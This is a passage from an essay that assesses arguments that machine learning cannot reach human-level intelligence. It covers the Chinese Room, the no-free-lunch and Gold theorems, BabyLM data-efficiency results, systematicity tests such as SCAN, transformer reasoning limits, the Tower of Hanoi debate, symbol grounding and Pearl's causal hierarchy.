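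The second step is also doubtful, because engineers do not always need a model that predicts what they are making. Farmers bred wheat and dogs for thousands of years without any theory of genetics, by keeping what worked. Training a network is similar, and it has produced programs that do things their makers could not predict or explain. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the trained network is itself a mathematical model, and that it fits only the fixed world of its training data. But their argument would then depend on how far a network's abilities extend beyond that data, which general facts about complex systems cannot establish.

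Landgrebe and Smith's second edition (2025) keeps the core argument. According to a summary of its changes, it extends the argument to language models, discusses knowing how to do things as well as knowing facts, and adds a chapter on the limits of physics. The new chapter may strengthen the claim that nobody can model complex systems exactly, but Rapaport's main objection, that an exact model is unnecessary, still applies.

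Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can excel in closed systems with fixed rules, so the mathematical results of 2026 do not refute them. In an interview quoted in Kinsella's *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Smith makes a claim that is easier to test, predicting that no machine will ever beat people at poker if the players can see each other. Asked whether he was 100% certain of the claims in his book with Landgrebe, Smith replied that it didn't matter, since "you only ever achieve greatness through bravery".

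Smith's poker prediction looks weak. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat four professionals at two-player poker over 120,000 hands without seeing them. It aimed for a strategy that would not lose on average against any opponent. Because a computer has no facial expressions to read, sitting opposite it would not have helped the professionals much. The prediction could still hold if the machine had to win by reading faces or had to have a readable face of its own.

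### Understanding and performance

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is probably the most famous argument against thinking machines, but it concerns understanding rather than ability. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with huge books of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker might have given. He still understands no Chinese. A computer running a program does only what he does, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

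A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the books and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system but still would not know what any of the characters meant. Defenders of the reply think a second mind of some sort might then exist in the same head, which Searle found absurd.

Searle's Chinese room argument grants that the program's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so it cannot show that a program will fail at any task. In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that among people who believe language models have passed this test, some infer that the models show signs of thinking, while others deny that they are intelligent. The two groups agree about how the models perform. Arguments that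 a computer could never be conscious also do not show that it will fail at a task, unless they add that the task requires consciousness.

A critic might still say that a lack of understanding will eventually cause mistakes, perhaps because nothing connects a language model's words to the things they name. Performance tests can provide evidence for or against this prediction. The Chinese Room doesn't support it, because the answers from Searle's room contain no mistakes.

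## Prior assumptions and the amount of data a learner needs

The arguments from Gödel's theorem and the Chinese Room apply to programs of every kind. Learning programs face the further difficulty of generalizing from a limited number of examples to new cases. Children seem to do this with far fewer examples than machines need. Critics take this difference as a sign that machines lack something, but they disagree about whether more data could make up for it.

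### The no-free-lunch theorem

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or nasty. A learner has tried six of the eight and must predict the other two. The six results do not logically determine the other two, so four combinations of tasty and nasty remain possible. The table shows how many mistakes three learners would make if all six tried bowls were nasty.

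| Truth about the two untried bowls | Learner predicts nasty, nasty | Learner predicts tasty, tasty | Learner predicts nasty, tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| nasty, nasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| nasty, tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| tasty, nasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| tasty, tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over every possible way of assigning two labels to unseen examples, any learner is wrong half the time, the same as a coin toss. A learner that assumes past patterns will continue does no better than one that assumes they will reverse. David Wolpert published the general theorem in the 1990s and concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

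That conclusion depends on giving the four possibilities equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that the tried bowls carry no information about the untried ones, in which case nobody could learn anything, and they see no reason to assume it. A weaker result still holds. For any method that goes straight from data to predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well, so every such method has an inductive bias.

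Real-world data has plenty of structure that a learner's bias can use. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, show that real datasets compress well, whereas fewer than one random string in 500 million can be compressed by even 30 bits. They also arranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into image-like grids and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still found patterns that held for unseen cases. Even untrained language models with random weights favoured simple sequences over complicated ones.

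Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, proved that some learners do better than others on average if simpler possibilities get more weight, as in Solomonoff induction. But a preference for simplicity does not determine how many examples a learner needs, and the paper's best methods are not practical programs.

Majumdar uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that "the capacity to learn any task" is not a coherent definition of general intelligence. He is right if "any task" includes every arbitrary labelling of data. But the theorem applies to human learners too, so it gives no reason to expect machines to fall short of people. The useful question is whether a network's assumptions suit the human world as well as a child's do. The longest debate about this concerns language.

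### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner who hears sentences of an unknown language one at a time. Every sentence of the language eventually appears, but nobody tells the learner that something is not a sentence. The learner knows which languages are possible and guesses one after each sentence. It succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes its guess after that.

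Suppose the first possible language contains only "ha", the second contains "ha" and "ha ha", the third adds "ha ha ha", and so on. One further language contains every string of ha's, however long. A malicious speaker repeats "ha" until the learner guesses the first language, which it must eventually do in case that is the right answer. The speaker then adds "ha ha" and repeats the two until the learner guesses the second language, continuing this way forever. Every sentence of the unlimited language eventually appears, yet the learner never settles on it. If the learner instead guesses the unlimited language early and the true language is a smaller one, no sentence it hears will ever contradict its guess.

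Gold proved that this happens with any collection containing all the finite languages and at least one infinite one, which includes the standard families of grammars in linguistics. He suggested several explanations for how children could still learn a language, including that they may get corrections that researchers overlook, or that the possible human languages may be a much smaller collection. Defenders of inborn grammar prefer the second explanation.

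The assumption of a malicious speaker is the weakest part of the argument, since parents do not choose sentences to mislead. If "ha ha" made up a tenth of all sentences, the chance of not hearing it in 100 random sentences would be about 1 in 38,000, so its absence would be good evidence that it was not in the language. In 1969 James Horning proved that a learner can identify a broad family of grammars from positive examples alone if the sentences come at random from a grammar with fixed probabilities. His method searches through the possible grammars, which would take far too long in practice.

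Another reply is that Gold's definition of learning is too strict. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a learner that only has to keep producing new, correct sentences can succeed for any list of infinite languages, even where identifying the language is impossible. This task is closer to what a language model does, but the learner may use only a small part of the language, and a speaker limited to a few safe constructions would not be talking as people do.

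Even within Gold's framework, the theorem does not show that the assumptions a learner needs must be about grammar. If the "ha" example had only a thousand languages, a learner could succeed by always guessing the smallest one that fitted the data, a rule that is not specific to language.

### Whether children hear enough

To turn "The man who is hungry is ordering dinner" into a question, a child could move the first "is" to the front or move the "is" of the main clause. Both rules work for "The man is hungry", but the first turns the longer sentence into "Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?" Noam Chomsky's poverty of the stimulus argument holds that children may hardly ever hear the questions that would show which rule is right, and that they choose correctly because their minds are built to look for sentence structure. When Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got children aged three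 to five to ask such questions in 1987, none of them used the first rule. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz replied in 2002 that sentences that show the right rule are less rare than Chomsky supposed.

Language models offer a way to test this, since they have no built-in grammar. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. A common test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, collected the results:

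| Model or people | Words in training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, the best design | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | | about 90% |

Using the adults' majority judgment on each pair raises the human score to 96%. Models do much worse on constructions from the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On forming questions, models stayed close to chance at every amount of training text up to the limit. They tend to rely on word order in cases where children use sentence structure.

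The competition also gives the models an advantage by letting them go through their text ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models have not refuted Chomsky's argument, but have not confirmed it either, since a better general-purpose learner might still succeed.

Other results suggest that grammar takes less data to learn than other parts of language. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the small models in that year's competition did about as well on the grammar test BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The small models did worse than people on tests of understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They were also well behind children in noticing when a speaker breaks the rules of cooperative conversation.

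Results from 2026 show that both a network's design and its training text matter. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, added a component that handles relations between words separately from the words. Trained on 10 million words, their networks beat ordinary ones on BLiMP, especially on rules that depend on sentence structure, but enlarging the component brought no further gain. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, scored 11 points above their baseline and led the multilingual track at the time of their entry, partly by having a large language model summarise and translate the training text. Preparing the text this way is good engineering but gives weaker evidence about children, because the large language model was trained on far more words than a child ever hears.

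### Impossible languages

Chomsky has also objected that language models would learn languages no human could, and that their success with real ones therefore explains nothing. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English text in ways not found in any known language, for instance by shuffling the words or by marking whether a verb was singular or plural with a symbol placed exactly four words after it. GPT-2 models learned the altered versions less well than English.

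Shuffled text is harder for any learner to predict, so the counting rule is the fairer test. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Imry Ziv and colleagues tested more languages and more alterations, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version as easily as the real one. The evidence that these networks share human preferences is therefore weak. This matters for the claim that they learn as people do, but much less for the claim that they could reach human-level ability, since a learner that can also pick up impossible languages may still learn French well.

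### Fifty million words and ten trillion

Bazin and colleagues cite studies in which children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. They estimate that current language models train on trillions of words. A child hearing 10 million words a year would need 100,000 years to hear one trillion. Meta reported training its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion text fragments. That is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 200,000 times what a child hears by age five.

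Comparing the amount of text that language models and children learn from is not entirely fair. Much of the models' text is about law, chemistry or programming, which five-year-olds do not know, and children also learn by seeing, touching and acting. But infants need very little data to learn some abstract patterns. Brasoveanu and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which seven-month-olds who had heard syllables in a pattern such as ABA recognised the pattern in new syllables. By contrast, Charpentier and colleagues note that a language model develops the mechanism for picking up patterns from examples in its prompt only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion fragments of text.

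### Tenenbaum's alternative

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks the gap exists because AI companies start in the wrong place. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he argues that brains come equipped to build models of the world and use them to choose actions, and that language later extends this ability. AI companies instead start with a learner that predicts patterns and hope the rest will emerge. He thinks this explains why GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a hard national mathematics contest in December 2025 but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders.

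He proposes using probabilistic programs for the reasoning. These programs make random choices, so running them many times shows which outcomes are likely. They handle evidence by Bayesian inference, starting with a probability for each possibility and revising it as facts come in. Suppose, with invented figures, that one canoeist in five is strong, and that strong canoeists win 80% of races and the others 40%. Out of 100 canoeists, 16 strong ones and 32 others would win, so a winner called Ness has a one in three chance of being strong. If Ness had taken an energy drink that raises an ordinary canoeist's chance of winning to 70%, the same calculation gives 16 strong winners and 56 others, and the probability that Ness is strong falls to 22%.

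In one study, Tenenbaum's group asked people to imagine red and yellow blocks stacked on a table, based on a written description, and to judge whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model translated the description into a program that simulated the blocks, and the simulations predicted people's answers well. But cognitive scientists had written part of the program in advance, so the study doesn't show how a mind would acquire that part.

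A newer prototype has a language model write a small program for each problem. On stories about canoe races and other team sports, including stories with unexpected details such as an energy drink, its judgments were closer to people's than those of a language model working alone.

This is good evidence that the combination can work, though Tenenbaum says it has done so only on small problems so far. His experiments measure whether a system answers as people do, so they show more about human-like reasoning than about human-level performance. The prototype also relies on a language model trained on a great deal of text, so it has not closed the data gap, although he expects that much smaller language models would be enough. It is a hybrid rather than machine learning alone, but its hand-built part is shrinking, since the learned model now writes the description of the world and people supply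 mainly the machinery for inference.

### Learning slowly and failing to learn

There is strong evidence that machines learn less efficiently than children. This is often conflated with the claim that machines cannot reach the same ability, which inefficiency alone does not show. Bazin and colleagues write that consistently high scores on grammar still require "inhuman amounts of data", which is a claim about efficiency. Tenenbaum calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars".

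Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for how much data a learner needs, unlike definitions that list abilities. Needing a lot of data limits what a learner can do when examples are scarce. AlphaZero needed millions of games to learn chess, but this did not hold it back because it could generate them by playing itself. If a disease has only forty recorded cases, however, more money cannot produce another on demand. A machine could still do well with so few cases if its earlier training had given it assumptions that suit the disease, as a doctor's training does. Whether it has such assumptions depends on what it learned from its training text, and the number of words in that text is not enough to determine this.

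## Combining known parts in new ways and reasoning over many steps

People need few examples partly because they can handle new cases by combining parts they already know. A child who has just learned the verb "skip" can follow "skip backwards" without having heard the phrase. Some critics have argued since the 1980s that neural networks lack this ability. Others argue that networks fail when a problem takes many steps, even if each step is easy.

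### The argument from systematicity

In 1988 Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* starts from the fact that no native speaker understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this systematicity. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might lack it. They could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's. Fodor and Pylyshyn think that thought in general is systematic too, even in animals. They bet that no animal could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but be unable to learn the reverse.

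Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John because thoughts have parts. A mind that builds the first thought out of separate symbols for John, the girl and loving has everything it needs to build the second. But in many networks of the 1980s, a single unit stood for a whole thought, so a network could have a unit for one of these thoughts without having a unit for the other. A modeller could always add the missing unit, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this only stipulates systematicity, and that a theory of the mind has to include a mechanism that produces it every time.

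This leaves connectionists with a dilemma, stated in the abstract of *Systematicity redux*. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are not an adequate theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a system of symbols, they describe only the hardware that system runs on, and so are no alternative to the symbolic theory.

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, replied that a network can represent parts without having a unit for each whole. In a small version of his scheme, John is the pair of numbers (1, 0) and the girl is (0, 1). The lover role is also (1, 0), and the loved-one role is (0, 1). The network multiplies each number for a person by each number for that person's role, which gives four numbers per person. It then adds the two sets of four, position by position. "John loves the girl" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "the girl loves John" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). Anyone can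 fill either role, and a simple calculation recovers who fills which.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, point out that even Smolensky accepted that networks need considerable ingenuity to get what symbols provide automatically. They also concede that a symbolic system can be unsystematic if someone writes odd enough rules, for instance a grammar in which only John can be a lover. The two kinds of system differ in what they do by default, so systematicity is a matter of inductive bias.

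The dilemma is serious for a theory of the mind, but it matters much less to an engineer, who can accept a network that implements a system of symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could do this. The engineer needs to know whether training on examples will produce such a network.

### Jumping twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" means two jumps, and "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times. Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants of the recurrent network, a design that reads a sentence one word at a time, and trained each five times. The table shows the best average score on each test.

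| Commands in the test | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", seen in training only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", seen in training only by itself | 1.2% |

The networks handled "turn left" because commands such as "walk left" also include a left turn, so the networks had often seen that action within longer sequences, but they had seen a jump only as the answer to "jump". One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed at the shorter "jump right and turn left". Adding examples of "jump" in combination raised the score gradually, to 38% with 8 examples and 88% with 32, whereas someone who had grasped the rule for "twice" would not need any.

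The test with "jump" may be a little unfair. A learner that has met a word only by itself could reasonably conclude that it always stands alone, as "hello" nearly does. People know that "jump" is a verb like "walk", but Lake and Baroni accept that a network may have no evidence of this. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) likewise argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. The networks' failure on longer sequences is harder to excuse, because they had seen every word used in many combinations. Part of the difficulty was ending the output at the right point, but when Lake and Baroni supplied the correct length, the best network still got only 60% right.

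### Practice at learning new languages

Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training instead of looking for a better network. They used a small transformer, the design behind most language models, with about 1.4 million weights. In each of 100,000 training rounds, it received a new miniature language with a few made-up words, example phrases with their meanings, and new phrases to translate into rows of colored circles. A word that meant "red" in one round could mean "repeat three times" in another, so memorizing meanings was useless and the network had to get better at working them out from the examples. Lake and Baroni then froze the weights.

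In one experiment, 25 people studied 14 examples, learning for instance that "dax" meant a red circle and "dax fep" meant three of them, and then translated 10 new phrases. They got 80.7% right, and a neural network got 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

The close match is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human mistakes into the network's training answers at roughly the human rate. Their best network made no mistakes on this test when it always gave its most probable answer, which is better evidence of its ability. The same kind of training also reduced the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test from 99% to 0.2%, but the error rate on SCAN's longer sequences was 100%. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, but that it will not by itself enable a standard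 network to handle tasks unlike them.

Lake and Baroni's study shows that an ordinary network can learn to combine familiar parts systematically. They also say that it successfully addresses Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but Goodale and Mascarenhas dispute this. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why all human minds are systematic, and a network that behaves systematically after practice does not explain that. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may also get better at combining words through practice, but they admit that children do not practise on thousands of invented grammars.

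Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested how systematic the network's behaviour was. They gave the version that Lake and Baroni had trained without human mistakes 100 new phrases from the same grammar. It translated 51 correctly however the words and colors were paired, and 25 incorrectly every time. One phrase differed by a single word from a phrase the network handled well, but the network translated it correctly in only 46% of 4,320 pairings, or 70% if a second possible reading also counts. With one order of the examples, it scored 62% on this phrase when the new color was green and 16% when it was yellow.

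The network was trained on rules that produced between two and eight circles. It could not learn to repeat something just once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without any rules that produced four circles, it could not reliably repeat something four times, although its training had included three and five.

Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new phrases, so they can only suspect that people would do better. They are surely right about repeating something four times. The network had learned a collection of lengths instead of the general idea of repetition. But it was tiny and trained on only one kind of puzzle, whereas a large language model is trained on an enormous variety of text. GPT-4 scored 58% on the task, so that variety did not solve the problem in 2023, but this result is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

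A 2022 result suggested that the way a model works through a problem matters as much as its training. Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a language model 14 worked examples that showed how to split a SCAN command into shorter commands and solve those first. The model then got at least 99% of commands right, including the long ones that the earlier networks had got wrong.

### Why written steps help

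A transformer passes a text through a fixed number of layers to produce the next fragment, so it does the same number of rounds of calculation whether the question is easy or hard. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups in a row, and a text lists 1,000 rearrangements of the cups. Following the ball one rearrangement at a time takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. A model with 100 layers that has to name the final position immediately does not have enough layers to follow the ball this way.

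The model could take a shortcut by combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, all at once, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. With 1,000 rearrangements, the first round leaves 500, and ten rounds are enough because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays the same.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a formal version of this. If a transformer stores its numbers with limited precision, everything it can compute in one pass belongs to a class of problems called TC<sup>0</sup>. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems when each component only checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The class includes adding and multiplying long numbers. It does not include following the cups through an arbitrarily long list, unless two classes that most theorists believe are different turn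 out to be the same.

Writing down intermediate results changes this, because the model can read what it has already written on each new pass. If it writes down the ball's position after every rearrangement, each pass only has to combine the latest position with the next rearrangement. With 1,000 such steps, the calculation goes through 100,000 layers in sequence instead of 100. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a transformer allowed a polynomial number of written steps can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

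These results bear on the claim that no setting of the weights would give a language model human-level ability. The 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots", for example, often compares language models to n-gram models, which choose the next word by looking only at the last few. Guerzhoy points out that an n-gram model cannot add two arbitrary whole numbers. A transformer can represent a method for doing so in a single pass, and with written steps it can represent far more. The theorems do not show that training will find suitable weights, or that a trained model will carry out a long calculation without error.

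### The Tower of Hanoi

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many models to write out long reasoning before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested several of these reasoning models on puzzles that can be made harder one piece at a time. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg. The player can move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

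To move ten disks, the player has to move the top nine out of the way, move the largest, and move the nine back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution for n disks takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

Claude solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more disks their scores fell to around zero. They also wrote out less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which their scores collapsed, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference.

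The theorem about written steps suggests that this failure is not a limit on what a transformer could do. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple solution. On every odd move, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always going round the pegs in the same direction. On every even move, they make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. A suitable network could do this for as long as it had room to write, so the failure must come from what the models had learned.

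Small errors could account for much of it. The table shows the chance of a perfect solution if every move is equally likely to be right and mistakes go uncorrected.

| Disks | Moves | 99% reliable per move | 99.9% reliable per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Even someone who averaged one mistake per thousand moves would usually fail with ten disks. Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on the same puzzles, and many people would surely slip when listing hundreds of moves without touching a disk. But the models' errors were less regular than those in the table. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before the 50th with twelve, even though the same method works for both.

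### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says the AI model Claude Opus mostly wrote, made three objections:

- The models ran short of room. Listing a solution takes about ten fragments of text per move, so a limit of 64,000 fragments allows 12 or 13 disks at most. Some models stopped early and explained that they did not want to make the answer too long.
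- Some puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With a boat for three, this is impossible for six or more pairs, but the experiment counted those cases as failures.
- Models could solve larger towers in another form. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, several models nearly always got it right.

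The objection that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the rule that a boat for three can get at most five pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger crossings from the revised version of their paper, along with all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

The objection about length is weaker. Lawsen admits that the models failed well before they reached the limit, and suggests that they misjudged how much space they had left. But the models made illegal moves, whereas a model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list. With eight disks, the first wrong move was typically around the 40th of 255.

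Lawsen's program test shows that the models knew the method, although he ran too few trials for reliable figures. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have learned the program from its training text. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to measure reasoning, and they compare using tools to solving an integral with software in an exam. Excluding tools is fair for finding out what a model can do by itself, but less fair for testing human-level performance, since a sensible person who needed 32,767 moves would also write a program.

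The river crossing puzzle is better evidence for the sceptics. Claude could not solve it with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, so the length of the answer and the build-up of small errors do not explain the failure. Shojaee and colleagues think the web probably had few examples of this puzzle for the models to train on. If so, the models were relying on familiarity, as the networks in the SCAN experiments did.

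### Long reasoning with a checker

One mistake ruins a solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi because the model gets no feedback that the move was wrong. If a checker rejected every wrong move and let the model try again, a model that got each move right 99% of the time would finish in about 1,033 attempted moves. Without the checker, it would solve the puzzle about three times in 100,000.

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can find a model's mistakes. The Lean proof that Alpöge made with Claude is thousands of times longer than any solution in the Apple experiments, and every step had to pass the checker. Shojaee and colleagues asked how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. A Lean proof is a kind of code, so their question now has a fairly clear answer. A model can make many mistakes and still produce something very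 long and completely correct if a reliable checker finds the mistakes.

Such a proof does not show how well a model can reason through a long argument without a checker, and few everyday problems come with a checker. Someone trying to work out why a friendship ended has to notice without help if an early assumption was wrong. The reasoning models of 2025 were poor at this even with puzzles. On the hardest ones, Claude often settled on a wrong answer early and kept to it for the rest of its reasoning.

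## What training on text leaves out: reference, causes and the physical world

Even a language model that combined familiar parts perfectly and made no mistakes in long calculations could know about coconuts only from sentences. Critics have long argued that no amount of additional text can make up for this. Some focus on reference, the link between words and things, and others on causes and effects.

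### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols can get their meaning from anything except more symbols. He imagined learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, much as scholars decipher ancient scripts, because they know what sort of things people write about. Someone with no first language would only ever get from one meaningless symbol to another.

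Harnad's own answer relied on learning. A neural network would learn the visual features that distinguish horses from other things, and "horse" would name the resulting category. Anyone who had learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way could then learn "zebra" from the definition "a horse with stripes". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticizing programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, whereas Searle meant his Chinese Room to count against neural networks too. But a language model in pre-training is a neural network that receives only symbols, so Harnad's problem applies to it as well.

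*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates the problem with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well, since its replies only have to be coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's version turned out, the octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, but "Cool idea, great job!" satisfies her. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, which are all she has. The octopus cannot help because it has never connected any word with an object.

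### Two claims in one story

Bender and Koller's strong claim is that a system trained only on form, the observable marks and sounds of language, cannot learn meaning even in principle. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which concerns things outside language. Data that contain only the expressions leave out what speakers intend. The weaker claim is that such a system lacks useful knowledge and will therefore sooner or later produce statements that someone who knew the objects would not make.

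Guerzhoy treats the strong claim as a category error argument, which no test result could refute, and the weaker one as a claim about what a model can learn from a feasible amount of text. Only the weaker claim bears on whether a system performs as well as people.

Bender and Koller's prediction about models trained only on text has not done well so far. They asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, to complete "Three plus five equals" and got answers including seven and ten. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". GPT-3, released a year after GPT-2, could do such sums, and the main difference was scale. Guerzhoy suggests that either the limit lay further off than Bender and Koller thought or something like a world model can be learned from text. GPT-2's advice about a bear attack included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. Chat models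 now give sensible advice about bears because people have written so much of it, whereas the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment learned from only two people, who had apparently never mentioned a bear.

Bender and Koller foresaw the objection that there is a lot of text to learn from. They answered that people constantly find new things to say, so the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But the octopus could also generalize. Suppose A, one of the two people whose messages it intercepts, always complains of wet firewood the day after she mentions rain. A learner whose inductive bias favors short explanations will do better by treating rain as something that wets wood than by storing each conversation. It would then know something about rain without ever having experienced it.

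Defenders of text have also attacked the strong claim directly. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) describes their main argument, from Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, that meaning arises from how a system's internal states relate to one another. A related idea is that a model can represent the world by sharing its structure, as a map does. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that they could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal numbers of Llama 2, a language model. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus story is strongest if causal contact with objects is the only way to represent them. The story is much weaker if shared structure is enough.

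The relations between words don't fully determine what the words refer to. A system trained only on text could work out every relation between "left", "right", "north" and "east" and still have the whole arrangement the wrong way round, though very little contact with the world would correct it. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 what "left" meant on a small grid drawn in text, and the largest version could often work out "right" for itself. It also coped with rotated grids, which it could hardly have memorised.

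In 2021 William Merrill and colleagues proved that if every expression in a language has the same value wherever it appears, a learner can work out how to treat expressions correctly from assertions about which ones are equal. If values depend on context, as a variable's value does in a computer program, there are languages for which no learner can do this. Ordinary speech depends heavily on context ("she", "here", "the other one"), so the theorem gives some support to Bender and Koller, though it doesn't show how often a language model will go wrong in practice.

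### Seeing, doing and imagining

The second argument concerns causes. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, divides questions into three levels:

1. Seeing: how does one observation change what to expect of another? Customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.
2. Doing: what will happen if someone intervenes? A shop may want to know what doubling the price would do to sales.
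3. Imagining: what would have happened if things had gone differently? Would Kennedy be alive if Oswald had not shot him?

Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, holds that data from one level cannot by themselves settle questions at a higher level. Suppose X and Y are two lights, each either on (1) or off (0). In model A, a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X. In model B, a hidden fair coin sets both lights.

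| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both lights on | half the time | half the time |
| Both lights off | half the time | half the time |
| One on, one off | never | never |
| Y is on after someone forces X on | always | half the time |

Anyone who only watches the lights will see the same thing in both models. A billion observations would be no more help than a hundred, and a larger network would not help either, because the data do not contain the information needed to tell the models apart.

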